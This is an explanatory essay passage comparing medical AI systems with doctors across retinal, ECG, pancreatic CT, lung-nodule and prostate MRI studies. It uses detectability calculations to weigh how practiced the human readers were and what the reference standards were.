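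Differences in AUC become harder to interpret near the top of the scale, because the AUC cannot go above 1. The detectability index, *d′*, does not have this limit. Suppose that the impressions from women's photographs follow a bell curve and those from men's follow another of the same width. Then *d′* is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations. The difference between the impressions from a random man and a random woman has a mean of *d′* and a standard deviation of √2. The viewer is right whenever that difference is positive, which gives

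*d′* = √2 × z(proportion correct),

where z(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion *p* of the curve below it. For the taught ophthalmologists, z(0.659) is 0.41, so *d′* is 0.58.

| Judge | Proportion correct or AUC | *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists, before teaching | 0.516 | 0.06 |
| Ophthalmologists, after teaching | 0.659 | 0.58 |
| Laypeople, after teaching | 0.662 | 0.59 |
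| The study's network, public photographs | 0.658 | 0.58 |
| The study's network, hospital photographs | 0.728 | 0.86 |
| A network with an AUC of 0.97 | 0.970 | 2.66 |

On this scale the best networks separate the sexes more than four times as well as the taught ophthalmologists did.

The calculation assumes that participants judge each photograph on its own, without favoring the left or right side of the screen, and that the pairs are random and about as difficult as the photographs used to test the networks. The comparison is only approximate, because Delavari and colleagues don't report how their network did on the pairs that people saw, and the network with an AUC of 0.97 was tested on different collections.

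The bell curves are also an assumption, but it can be checked for networks. If the curves are right, an AUC of 0.97 should correspond to an accuracy of about 91% on single photographs. The National Institute for Informatics (2023) in Japan trained networks on 131,031 photographs and reported an AUC of 0.971 and an accuracy of 92.0%. (This also addresses Dieck and colleagues' 2020 complaint that nobody had replicated the Google result.) For the German networks, an AUC of 0.92 implies an accuracy of 84%, which is what the researchers found.

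The same assumptions allow a comparison of the two experiments on people. Judging a single photograph is harder than choosing between two, so the formula becomes *d′* = 2 × z(proportion correct) for someone with no bias toward either answer. The quiz average of 54% gives a *d′* of 0.20, compared with 1.90 for the network of Dieck and colleagues. The people taught in Vancouver had a *d′* of 0.58, so they would have scored about 61% on the quiz.

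The participants scored 66%, and could hardly have done much better with the weak features they learned. A feature that differs by 0.30 standard deviations between men and women has a *d′* of 0.30 by itself. If the five features were independent, their combined *d′* would be the square root of the sum of their squared *d′* values, which is 0.55, or 65% correct in a forced choice. Four of the five describe the same vessels and must overlap considerably, so the real limit for these features is probably lower. Delavari and colleagues reached much the same conclusion by comparing people with their network, and suggested that people had learned everything the team had managed to extract from it.

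### Features that people can measure

Stronger features do exist. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020), the paper that prompted the letter about the quiz, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues started with features that eye doctors already knew how to measure. They took fundus photographs of 112 healthy young Japanese volunteers and measured the color of the retina around the optic disc, the shape of the disc, and the angles and curvature of the main vessels. They then used a statistical formula to predict sex from these measurements.

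The formula had an AUC of 0.779. The Japanese team's abstract gives this as an accuracy of 77.9%, and Delavari and colleagues repeat the description. The difference matters because 76 of the 112 volunteers were men, so a program that always answered "man" would have been right 68% of the time. Delavari and colleagues object that the team compared about 40 features without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the differences may be flukes. This objection applies less to the AUC, because the team predicted each person's sex with a formula fitted to the other 111.

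The result held up in a larger group. *Sex determination using color fundus parameters in older adults* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to 1,653 people over 40 on the island of Kumejima, with 42 measurements for each photograph, and obtained an AUC of 0.804. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2024) named the formula's output the fundus sex index, which runs from 0 for the most masculine retina to 1 for the most feminine. Men averaged 0.35 and women 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in each group, so their scores overlap considerably.

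AUCs of 0.779 and 0.804 correspond to a *d′* of 1.1 and 1.2, about twice that of the people taught in Vancouver. A person marked the anatomy and a computer weighed the features, so these are not human scores in the usual sense. The method was also slow, taking an expert about ten minutes per photograph in the 2020 study. The later version is partly automatic, but *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* excluded 555 of 2,208 normal eyes because their features could not be measured. Still, features that people can see and name carry a good deal more information than either group of participants used.

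Yamashita and colleagues think people find the task so hard because human eyes have trouble picking up a pattern made of many weak clues. No single feature in their formula stood out. Even together, the features reached an AUC of only 0.80, well short of 0.97, and the group acknowledged in a March 2026 paper that its measurements may not fully capture the differences between the sexes.

### Chicks and hands

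A much older experiment shows what brief teaching can do when there is one strong feature to look for. Egg producers want to separate male chicks from female ones soon after hatching, and the visible difference is in a bump about the size of a pinhead. Professional sexers sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and are right more than 98% of the time. People thought the skill took years to learn.

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, watched and interviewed a man who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. They concluded that much of the skill depended on recognizing the shape of the bump, which is rounded in males and flat or pointed in females. They gave a one-page instruction sheet explaining this to students and university staff who had never sexed a chick. After reading it for about a minute, these novices improved from 60.5% to 84% on a set of 18 pictures. A second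 group, who took the test twice without instructions, went from 59.0% to 54.1%. The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals, and the picture-by-picture correlation between their scores and the professionals' rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

Five professionals scored only 72% on the same pictures, which came from a guide to rare and difficult types. None of them had ever seen pictures of this kind, and at work they can also change the pressure of their fingers to make the shape of the bump clearer. Their score therefore doesn't show that they are worse at their job than people with a minute's instruction. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their novices could match the professionals on live birds.

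Delavari and colleagues cite this experiment to explain why their ophthalmologists learned no more than the laypeople. Perhaps the hard part is discovering the feature, and experience no longer helps once someone has pointed it out. That fits their results, but the chick novices reached 84% because the bump is a good clue. People given an equally clear explanation of five poor clues reached only 66%.

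Showing people labeled examples without naming a feature to look for may not help at all. Yune, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Human Perception*, trained a network to tell a patient's sex from a hand X-ray, another task that radiologists do not practice. It was right in 95.9% of 1,531 cases. On 50 of the X-rays, a radiologist with 15 years' experience scored 58% and one still in training scored 46%. The experienced radiologist then studied 70 other X-rays and the trainee studied 120, each labeled with the patient's sex and shown with a heat map of the areas the network had used. Neither found any pattern. When they took the test again, the experienced radiologist scored 58% and the trainee 42%.

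The experiment was small, with two people and 50 images, and all of the scores are consistent with guessing. The radiologists also had no practice test with feedback. But the network had classified all 50 X-rays correctly with complete confidence, so the images presumably contained the information needed. At least in adults, some of that information is in features that people can measure. Yune and colleagues cite a method that combined eight measurements of the hand and wrist bones and was 91% accurate in people over 18. That method does not apply to children, and half of the patients in their own data were about 12 or younger.

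### How far more practice might take people

Part of the gap between ophthalmologists and networks was due to lack of practice. Fifteen minutes of teaching took the ophthalmologists from chance to about the level of a network trained on more than 3,000 photographs. Their years of looking at retinas gave them no advantage before or after the teaching. Their score before teaching is therefore a poor measure of what people can learn to see.

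The best networks are far better at this than clinicians who have never learned it, which supports the unpracticed-task claim as usually stated. The claim also holds against people who have had a short lesson, since even a network that loses accuracy at a new hospital stays well ahead of them. Korot and colleagues' network was 78.6% accurate at Moorfields, equivalent to a *d′* of about 1.6, which is nearly three times that of the taught ophthalmologists.

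No published study appears to have given people long training with feedback in telling sex from retinal photographs. Researchers have tried longer training on practiced tasks. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans gave 15 people without medical experience nine training sessions. Nine such sessions on retinal photographs would be far more training than the 50 practice trials people had in each retinal experiment.

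People may not catch up with the best networks, because many weak clues may be too much for anyone to weigh by eye, and the Vancouver participants' scores dropped as soon as the practice pairs ended. But the experience of chick sexers suggests people could do much better than 66%. None of the sexers Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed could remember seeing a simple diagram of the bump during training. They learned by sexing live birds, with experts checking their calls, and took an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and two to six years to reach their best. They handled about a million birds a year. At that rate, a person could look through all 1.78 million of Google's training photographs in less than two years.

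## Familiar images, unfamiliar questions: experts tested outside their routine

Cardiologists routinely read electrocardiograms, but they rarely use one to look for a leaking heart valve. Radiologists read CT scans every day, but they rarely look for pancreatic cancer on a scan taken without contrast dye, because when they suspect it they order a scan with dye. Some of the best-known results in which AI outperformed doctors come from tasks like these, where specialists use a familiar kind of image to answer an unfamiliar question. The researchers used a better test to establish the correct answers and tested people on the same cases as the AI, so they largely met both requirements for a claim of superiority. But most of the people they tested had little practice at the question.

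### Structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. Doctors use it mainly to find abnormal rhythms, blocked arteries and past heart attacks. Structural heart disease is a fault in the heart's valves, walls or chambers. Doctors diagnose it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the beating heart. Echocardiograms cost more and require more expertise than ECGs, so many people with structural disease don't have one until they are seriously ill.

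EchoNext is a neural network that predicts from an ECG whether an echocardiogram would show structural heart disease. Researchers at Columbia University and the hospital system NewYork-Presbyterian published it in *Nature* in 2025. They had 1,245,273 ECGs, each paired with an echocardiogram from the same patient, and trained the network on about 800,000 of the pairs. The correct answers came from clinicians' echocardiogram reports. They are independent of anyone's reading of the ECG, but still rely on cardiologists to interpret the echocardiograms.

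According to NewYork-Presbyterian, 13 cardiologists did 3,200 ECG reviews, half of them with help from the AI EchoNext. EchoNext scored 77%, the cardiologists alone 64%, and the cardiologists with its help 69%. The hospital describes these figures as the share of structural heart problems identified, which would make them sensitivities. AJMC's *AI-Enhanced ECG Expands Access, Reduces Costs for Patients* (2025) reports them as accuracy, which is more plausible because it lists sensitivity separately. EchoNext had 77.3% accuracy, 72.6% sensitivity and 80.7% specificity, compared with 69.2%, 64.7% and 72.4% for cardiologists who saw its results.

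Those numbers are consistent only if about 42% of the reviewed ECGs came from people with structural disease. Always answering "no disease" would then have been right about 58% of the time, and the unaided cardiologists did only 6 points better. For yes-or-no answers on single cases, *d′*, the scale from the previous section, is z(sensitivity) + z(specificity), or about 1.5 for EchoNext. The cardiologists' 64% accuracy corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.7 if they did not favor either answer, not far above the 0.58 of the ophthalmologists taught to tell men's retinas from women's.

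The cardiologists' low scores are unsurprising given their training. Pierre Elias, who led the project, was taught in medical school that an ECG can't show heart failure or valve disease. In Physics World's *Deep-learning model outperforms cardiologists in identifying hidden heart disease* (2025), he said he had read more than 10,000 ECGs and still could not see what the network detected.

Access to EchoNext's results raised the cardiologists' accuracy by 5 points, but they would have gained 13 by copying its answers. The researchers wrote that this "warrants further exploration". Perhaps the cardiologists had no good way to tell which of EchoNext's answers to doubt, because they could not see the patterns behind them.

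*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) reports the only independent test among these results. It used EchoNext-Mini, a public version with the same architecture that the developers released with 100,000 ECGs, on 45,878 patients from another US hospital. The model's AUC was 0.790, compared with 0.820 on the developers' test set and 0.852 for the full model at its home hospitals. It did best on weakness of the right ventricle (0.837) and worst on thickening of the heart wall (0.679). Its probabilities for individual conditions were far too high. For narrowing of the aortic valve, it predicted an average risk of 40% in a group where 5% had the condition. Doctors could therefore use these scores to rank patients, but not to tell a patient the risk.

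### Pancreatic cancer on CT without contrast

Pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, the main form of pancreatic cancer, kills about 466,000 people a year. Doctors usually find it too late to operate. To look for it on CT, they inject a contrast dye that makes a tumor easier to distinguish from the surrounding tissue. Hospitals also perform huge numbers of CT scans without dye, for example to check the lungs, and these often include part or all of the pancreas. Radiologists long thought it impossible to identify the cancer on such scans.

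Cao, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, trained a system called PANDA to detect pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken without contrast. The scans came from 3,208 patients at a specialist center in Shanghai. Surgical pathology confirmed the tumors, and two years of follow-up confirmed that the controls were healthy. An experienced radiologist outlined each tumor on a contrast scan of the same patient, and software transferred the outline to the scan without contrast. PANDA could therefore learn from the locations of barely visible tumors, which radiologists are not normally shown.

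Two reader studies used the same 291 patients, of whom 108 had the cancer, 67 had another pancreatic lesion and 116 had neither. In one, 33 radiologists from 12 institutions, ranging from trainees to pancreatic specialists, read non-contrast scans, then read them again at least a month later with PANDA's output. In the other, 15 pancreatic imaging specialists read contrast scans. The table gives the results for identifying the cancer. The paper reports the readers' averages as differences from PANDA or from their own unaided scores, so the readers' percentages in the table are calculated from those differences.

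| Reader | Scan | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANDA | Without contrast | 92.6% | 97.3% |
| 33 radiologists | Without contrast | 58.5% | 91.0% |
| The same 33, with PANDA's output | Without contrast | 79.0% | 94.1% |
| 15 pancreatic specialists | With contrast | 79.6% | 96.8% |

PANDA's lead in sensitivity was 34 points over radiologists reading the scans without contrast and 13 points over specialists reading the scans they would normally use. For finding a lesion of any kind, the lead fell from 15 points to 3. The lead narrowed partly because the second group contained only specialists and partly because their images were clearer. The experiment can't separate these effects from the effect of practice. Still, Cao and colleagues say PANDA did better on scans without contrast partly because radiologists "have not been systematically trained" to find and diagnose lesions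 on them.

The remaining 13 points reflect a task that specialists do practice, and they favor the AI. The specialists seem to have noticed most of the tumors but classified some of them as another kind of lesion, which in a hospital would probably have led to more tests. They also knew only each patient's age and sex. The result was closer to a tie when Cao and colleagues compared PANDA with radiology reports by doctors who had the contrast scan, the clinical information and the patient's history. PANDA sorted 786 patients' lesions into eight types with 79.6% accuracy, and the researchers could conclude only that it was no more than 5 points less accurate than the reports.

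A 2026 study shows a similar pattern. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that an AI model had a sensitivity of 84% on scans without contrast, compared with 53.4% for unaided radiologists. For cancers under 20 mm, the model's sensitivity was more than 44 percentage points higher without contrast and more than 15 points higher with it. AuntMinnie's *AI models match physicians in pancreatic cancer detection on CT*, apparently about the same study, adds that the models' specificity was lower than the readers'. Some of the difference in sensitivity may therefore come from a lower cut-off for calling a scan positive. PANDA did not have this problem, since both its sensitivity and its specificity were higher.

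### Swelling of the macula in a flat photograph

Diabetes can make the macula, the central region of the retina, swell with fluid, which can damage sight. Injections help, and most major trials of them selected patients by macular thickness on optical coherence tomography (OCT). Eye specialists now use OCT to decide whom to treat. Most screening programs, which are supposed to check everyone with diabetes each year, can't afford OCT and take an ordinary photograph instead.

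A flat photograph does not show retinal thickness directly, so screeners look near the center of the macula for hard exudates, deposits that often accompany swelling. These deposits are a poor substitute for measuring thickness. In *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2020) cite one study in which only 42% of patients with hard exudates had swelling on OCT, and another in which a third of swollen eyes lacked such signs.

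The researchers, some of whom had worked on the Google retinal study, trained a network on 6,039 photographs from a hospital in Bangkok. For each photograph, doctors had measured the thickness of the macula on an OCT scan of the same eye. The network learned to predict from the photograph alone whether the macula was at least 250 micrometers thick. The researchers then compared it with three US retinal specialists on 1,033 photographs of 697 other patients, 27% of which showed a macula above that thickness.

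With the cut-off set to match the specialists' sensitivity, the network had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%. The specialists had sensitivities of 82% to 85% and specificities of 45% to 50%, meaning they wrongly flagged at least half of the eyes without swelling at the center. Their accuracy was 56% to 59%, lower than the 73% they would have achieved by never flagging anyone.

These poor scores reflect the rule more than the specialists' eyesight. The researchers asked the specialists to mark the presence and position of hard exudates, then tried several versions of the usual rule for turning those marks into a diagnosis. The network outperformed the specialists under every version. But the rule predates the injections, and nobody designed it to predict thickness at the center of the macula, so it will produce many false alarms no matter who applies it. The specialists also gave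 their best overall judgment of each photograph, which would make a fairer baseline, but Varadarajan and colleagues mainly compare the network with what they call "expert-derived rules".

They repeated the test on 990 photographs from the US screening service EyePACS, whose certified graders read such images as their job. The scanner's software measured the thickness, so the reference standard did not depend on human judgment. The network had 57% sensitivity and 91% specificity, compared with 55% and 79% for the graders. Its advantage in specificity was 12 points, compared with 30 to 35 against the specialists. The disease was much rarer in this group and the definition of swelling was different, so the smaller gap does not prove that the graders were more skilled than the specialists.

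A test with partly blacked-out photographs makes a shortcut less likely, because it shows that the information is concentrated where the swelling is. A network given only a circle around the fovea, with a radius of a quarter of the optic disc's diameter, still had an AUC of 0.75. With a radius of one disc diameter, the AUC was above 0.85, close to the 0.89 for the whole photograph.

### Naming the usual test

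EchoNext, a deep-learning model, outperformed cardiologists at predicting what an echocardiogram would show when both read ECGs. Physics World's headline said the model outperformed cardiologists at "identifying hidden heart disease," which most readers would take to mean that someone worried about their heart should see the model rather than a cardiologist. In practice, a cardiologist who suspects valve disease orders an echocardiogram. The study could not have found that EchoNext was better than cardiologists with echocardiograms, because it used cardiologists' echocardiogram reports as the correct answers.

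The same change applies to the other two results:

| Short claim | Claim with the usual test named |
|---|---|
| AI beats cardiologists at finding structural heart disease | AI beats cardiologists who have only an ECG. They would normally use an echocardiogram. |
| AI beats radiologists at finding pancreatic cancer | AI beats radiologists by a wide margin without contrast, and specialists by a smaller margin with it. They would also have the patient's history and could order an MRI or an ultrasound from inside the gut. |
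| AI beats retinal specialists at finding macular swelling | AI beats retinal specialists who have only a flat photograph. They would normally use OCT. |

*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested five cardiologists reading echocardiograms for severe narrowing of the aortic valve, with and without AI. Their average AUC was 0.865 unaided and 0.883 with AI guidance, a difference that was not statistically significant. The scores aren't directly comparable with those for ECGs because the disease and patients were different, but AI helped much less when the cardiologists were reading their usual test.

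### The value of a better cheap test

Doctors who want to use these systems can fairly reply that the comparison with specialists is irrelevant. Most people who have an ECG are not about to have an echocardiogram. Without EchoNext, a doctor would just glance at their ECG for something else. If the network finds disease that would otherwise go unnoticed, it helps them whether or not a trained person could have found it too. Elias makes this case in Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval*, where he says EchoNext "uses the cheaper test to figure out who needs the more expensive ultrasound."

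EchoNext did not have to outperform doctors to be cleared in the US either. The regulator cleared it on June 8, 2026, for use alongside standard care. According to Innolitics (2026), the supporting evaluation covered 102,219 patients at four sites and had no comparison group.

In an eight-month trial run, the developers used EchoNext on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram, without telling the patients' doctors. It flagged more than 7,500 as high-risk. Over the following year, 55% of those had an echocardiogram, and nearly three-quarters of these turned out to have structural disease, twice the usual rate for a first echocardiogram. So the doctors found roughly 3,000 of the flagged cases by their ordinary methods. NewYork-Presbyterian estimates that testing everyone flagged might have found another 2,000. That is probably optimistic, because it assumes that disease was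 equally common among flagged patients whose doctors saw no reason to order the test.

There is also one striking case. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* describes a 45-year-old man who came to an emergency department short of breath after exposure to wildfire smoke. Doctors treated him for asthma and discharged him when he improved. EchoNext had flagged his ECG as part of a trial, and the echocardiogram that followed showed advanced disease of the heart muscle. He had a transplant six months after the diagnosis. A single case can't show how often this happens or how many healthy people have unnecessary scans. That is a question for the trial, which covers eight emergency departments. (Elias founded the company that sells EchoNext, and NewYork-Presbyterian has invested in it.)

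PANDA has more evidence from routine use, but the results are more mixed. Cao and colleagues ran it on the records of 20,530 consecutive patients. It found 31 lesions that doctors had missed at the first visit, five of them cancers, and one patient had surgery intended to cure a small tumor. The researchers estimated that in general screening, an upgraded version would produce about 100 false alarms for every 11 cancers it found. They note that this ratio is better than mammography's, citing a figure of 4.4% for the share of mammography alarms that are real.

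A prospective trial of PANDA began in Ningbo, in eastern China, in November 2024. The Decoder's *AI tool catches pancreatic cancer in routine scans before symptoms appear* reports that the system has since analyzed more than 180,000 scans. It flagged 1,400 patients, according to R&D World, and doctors decided that only about 300 needed further tests. PANDA often mistakes inflammation of the pancreas for a tumor. Ajit Goenka, a Mayo Clinic radiologist who works on early diagnosis of the same cancer, objected that hundreds of people may have "faced the terror of a potential pancreatic cancer diagnosis" for nothing. If the 1,400 patients came from those 180,000 scans, PANDA raised about 1,100 unneeded alarms, or 0.6% of scans. That rate is low, but it is several times the 0.1% in the screening estimate, although the Ningbo flags may include lesions other than cancer.

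Whether screening with PANDA does more good than harm depends on how many cancers it finds early enough to cure and what happens to the people it wrongly flags. We can learn little about either from its 34-point lead over radiologists. MedPath's *Research of the Application of Pancreatic Cancer Screening Artificial Intelligence Model* lists a trial that comes closer to addressing these questions, in which researchers randomly assign radiologists to work with or without the upgraded version.

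An unusually direct comparison supports the argument for a cheap test for macular swelling. Screening programs already rely on people to read flat photographs, so a network that reads them better could replace that step. Among patients with moderate diabetic eye disease whom the exudate rule would have referred urgently, 77% in the Thai data and 88% in the US data did not have swelling at the center of the macula. In a clinic with few specialists, those referrals take appointments from people who need treatment.

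### A three-question test

The cheap-test argument supports using these systems, but it doesn't settle what they show about expertise. For that, we need to know how practiced the human readers were. Three questions give a reasonable answer:

- Were the readers trained on this question?
- Do they get feedback on it, by finding out whether their answers were right?
- Do they answer it at work, from this kind of image?

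Each covers something the others miss. Elias has read more than 10,000 ECGs at work, but not to answer this question. Screening graders answer their question every day, but if they never receive the OCT results, they may keep applying a bad rule indefinitely. And people can, like those ophthalmologists, get training and feedback in a short course without ever doing the task at work.

The table lists answers to the questions for the groups in this section, with sex prediction for comparison. Several answers are judgment calls, especially those about feedback, which the studies hardly discuss.

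| Readers and question | Trained? | Feedback? | At work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists: sex from a retinal photograph | No | No | No |
| Cardiologists: structural disease from an ECG | Mostly no | Available, rarely used | Rarely |
| Radiologists: pancreatic cancer without contrast | Not systematically | Sometimes, and late | Only in passing |
| Retinal specialists: macular swelling from a flat photograph | Yes, by an old rule | Yes, if they compare with OCT | Rarely without OCT |
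| Screening graders: the same | Yes, by an old rule | Probably little | Yes |
| Pancreatic specialists: pancreatic cancer with contrast | Yes | Yes, from surgery and follow-up | Yes |

Echocardiograms could give cardiologists excellent feedback on their ECG readings, since the two tests are often done within days of each other (the median gap in Otabor and colleagues' data was two days). A cardiologist who wrote down a guess from each ECG before seeing the echocardiogram results would be practicing the task that EchoNext was trained to do. None of these studies tried this, so the 64% is a fair measure of cardiologists' current ability but may be well below what they could achieve with practice.

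The test applies to each comparison, not to the AI system. PANDA read the same 291 scans in both reader studies, but its 34-point lead over radiologists reading scans without contrast is close to a result on a task experts don't practice, while its 13-point lead over specialists reading scans with contrast is evidence for the claim about tasks they do practice.

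## Radiologists' own work: reader studies and screening trials

The comparison in which PANDA outperformed pancreatic specialists had 15 readers. Three other studies each compared an AI with more than 60 radiologists, on scans that radiologists read as part of their job. In June 2026, Peeters, Obreja and colleagues published the results of LUNA25, a challenge on lung nodules, in *Benchmarking of AI and Radiologists for Indeterminate Lung Nodule Malignancy Risk Estimation*. Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024) published the results of a prostate cancer challenge in *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025) reports PANORAMA, which used CT scans with contrast.

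All three have much the same design. The organizers published scans with known outcomes and invited teams worldwide to train an AI on them. They ran the submitted systems on other scans, which they had kept private, and had radiologists read a sample of the same cases. Tissue examination confirmed the cancers, and the patients counted as healthy had either a tissue result or years of follow-up without cancer. The correct answers didn't depend on anyone's reading of the scans, so these studies avoid the problem of using a panel's judgment as the truth.

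| | LUNA25 | PI-CAI | PANORAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | Low-dose CT of the lungs | MRI of the prostate | CT of the pancreas with contrast |
| Cases in the reader study | 300 nodules, 100 malignant | 400 examinations | 391 patients, 144 with cancer |
| Radiologists | 65 | 62 | 68 |
| AUC of the AI | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| AUC of the radiologists | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The AI beat the average radiologist in each study, and the difference was statistically significant every time.

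### Lung nodules

A lung nodule is a small spot on a chest scan, and most are harmless. LUNA25 covered nodules of 5 to 15 mm, which are hard to classify. The teams trained their systems on 6,163 nodules from a US screening trial, 555 of them malignant. The organizers then ran the systems on 468 nodules from European screening trials and picked the system with the highest AUC, one built by a German start-up.

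The radiologists assessed 300 of the same 468 nodules. According to LUNA25's *Reader Study*, they received one CT scan, the patient's age and sex, and the nodule's volume and diameter. They gave each nodule a risk score from 0 to 100 and classed it as low, intermediate or high risk. If intermediate and high both count as positive, the AI correctly classified 12% more of the malignant nodules than the radiologists at the same specificity, and had 20% fewer false positives at the same sensitivity. Radboudumc's *AI and radiologists benchmarked for malignancy risk stratification of lung nodules* (2026), a press release from the Dutch hospital that led the study, reports that the AI outscored 62 of the 65 radiologists.

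*Fusion of Radiomics and Gated Graph Attention Network*, a later study that used the public part of the data, reports that the reference standard was pathologists' confirmation for malignant nodules and stability during follow-up for benign ones. In the US trial, the benign nodules had remained stable for a median of at least six years.

The radiologists' AUC of 0.70 looks poor for people doing their own job, and is only a little above the 0.66 of the people who had 15 minutes' teaching on retinas. It is low partly because the organizers matched the malignant and benign nodules by size. Large nodules are more often cancerous, and radiologists rely heavily on size, so the matching removed one of their best clues. In practice they would also order another scan some months later to see whether the nodule had grown. Radiologists classify nodules every day, but rarely from the appearance of a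 single scan without size as a clue, so I would place LUNA25 between a practiced and an unpracticed task.

The way the organizers chose the AI also gave it a small advantage. They picked the winner by its performance on all 468 nodules, and the reader study used 300 of those, so luck probably helped the AI more than it helped the average of 65 radiologists. The AI's lead of 0.08 is probably too large to come from this alone.

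### Pancreatic cancer on scans with contrast

PANORAMA is closer to radiologists' ordinary work because CT with contrast is the usual first test for suspected pancreatic cancer. The 68 radiologists came from 40 centers in 12 countries and had a median of nine years' experience. The AI combined the three best entries in the challenge.

OncoDaily's *Findings from the PANORAMA study* reports that, at the cut-off closest to routine practice, the radiologists had a sensitivity of 85.6% and a specificity of 73.8%. At the same specificity, the AI missed 13 of the 144 cancers, while the radiologists missed 21. At the same sensitivity, it raised 48 false alarms among the 247 patients without pancreatic cancer, compared with the radiologists' 65. If radiologists treated even slight suspicion as positive, they would catch 96.1% of the cancers but raise 138 false alarms. The AI raised 85 when set to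 catch as many.

Finding eight more of 144 cancers raises sensitivity by about 6 points. PANDA's lead over specialists reading contrast scans was 13 points, but that study had different patients, and its readers also had to tell cancers from other lesions.

In *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer*, a commentary on PANORAMA, Hunsaker, Osta and Virostko (2026) praise the organizers for registering their analysis in advance and testing on scans that no developer had seen. Their most serious objection is that the study provides little evidence about small tumors, which surgeons have the best chance of curing. The median tumor size was 30.7 mm, and only 6% of tumors were at the earliest stage, T1. In earlier studies, AI systems had a sensitivity of 63% to 80% for pancreatic tumors under 2 cm.

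They also point out that the AI had to map suspicious lesions, and that the published paper does not evaluate these maps. The AI may have been responding to a widened duct upstream of the tumor rather than to the tumor itself. Radiologists look for the same sign, so this would not make the AI's answers wrong, but the AI might do worse on tumors that have not yet blocked a duct.

### Prostate cancer: one AI and two groups of radiologists

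PI-CAI is the most informative of the three studies because it compared the AI with both recruited radiologists and doctors' original readings from routine care. The AI clearly beat the recruited radiologists and tied with the routine-care readings.

Men with signs of prostate cancer, such as a raised level of PSA in the blood, often have an MRI scan before any biopsy. A radiologist scores the scan from 1 to 5 on the PI-RADS scale, and a score of 3 or more normally leads to a biopsy. If the biopsy finds cancer, a pathologist assigns it to one of five grade groups. Group 1 cancer rarely spreads, and many men with it need only monitoring, so Saha and colleagues counted only group 2 and above as clinically significant.

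In *PI-CAI Challenge*, a discussion of the study, the urologists Sayyid and Klaassen (2024) report that 809 people from 53 countries signed up in 2022 and submitted 293 algorithms. To build the AI, the organizers retrained the five best algorithms on 9,207 examinations from the Netherlands and averaged their outputs. The AI received two kinds of MRI sequence, the patient's age, PSA level and prostate volume, and the name of the scanner.

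The 62 radiologists worked at 45 centers in 20 countries and had a median of seven years' experience with prostate MRI. About three-quarters rated themselves as experts. The organizers divided the 400 examinations into four blocks of 100 so that nobody had to read them all. The radiologists had the same background figures as the AI, and for their final scores they also had an MRI sequence that the AI did not get. They couldn't see the patient's history or consult a colleague.

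With a PI-RADS score of 3 or more counted as positive, the radiologists averaged 89.4% sensitivity and 57.7% specificity. At the same specificity, the AI detected 6.8% more of the significant cancers. At the same sensitivity, it produced 50.4% fewer false positives and flagged 20% fewer of the group 1 cancers, which doctors generally prefer not to find.

To compare the AI with routine care, Saha and colleagues used all 1,000 test examinations and the PI-RADS scores given during that care. At least one of 18 radiologists at the participating centers had read each scan. These radiologists had one to 21 years' experience, had access to the patient's history, and could ask colleagues about difficult cases. The table compares the results, with *d′* as an overall measure.

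| Reader | Examinations | Sensitivity | Specificity | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 recruited radiologists | 400 | 89.4% | 57.7% | 1.4 |
| AI | The same 400 | 89.4% | 79.1% | 2.1 |
| Routine readings | 1,000 | 96.1% | 69.0% | 2.3 |
| AI | The same 1,000 | 96.1% | 68.9% | 2.3 |

The AI did slightly better on the 1,000 examinations than on the 400. Its lead disappeared because the routine readings were so much better than the recruited radiologists'. (Averaging people who use different cut-offs lowers *d′* somewhat, so the real gap between the two groups of radiologists is probably a little smaller than the table suggests.)

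In practical terms the result was a tie, but accounts of the formal verdict differ. The organizers planned to test whether the AI was non-inferior, meaning no more than 5 points worse. The confidence interval for the difference in specificity went down only to −4 points, which would usually be enough. But according to Sayyid and Klaassen, the plan also required the difference itself to be above zero, and it was −0.1 points. Saha and colleagues therefore wrote that "non-inferiority was not confirmed", while Sayyid and Klaassen say the AI was non-inferior.

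### Why routine readings did better

Sayyid and Klaassen attribute the better routine results to the patient's history, the chance to consult colleagues and present cases at meetings, and familiarity with the hospital's way of scanning. None of the recruited radiologists worked at the centers that supplied the scans. They read the scans on an online system that may have differed a good deal from the one they used at work, and their decisions didn't affect any patient's treatment. The study can't separate these effects, or rule out that the 18 routine radiologists were better at reading prostate MRI.

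Part of the difference may also come from the reference standard. Doctors biopsied the spots that the routine radiologist had found suspicious. Patients with no such spots had either no biopsy or one that sampled the prostate in a standard pattern, so a cancer the radiologist missed was less likely to be found.

For example, suppose that 240 of 1,000 men have significant cancer. The routine radiologist flags 220 of them and misses 20. The AI also flags 220, including 10 of the men the radiologist missed. Both have a true sensitivity of 92%. Suppose also that follow-up reveals only 10 of the 20 cancers the radiologist missed, and that the AI had flagged five of those 10. The study would then count 230 cancers. The radiologist would appear to have found 220 of them (96%) and the AI 215 (93%). The other five cancers that only the AI found would count as false alarms.

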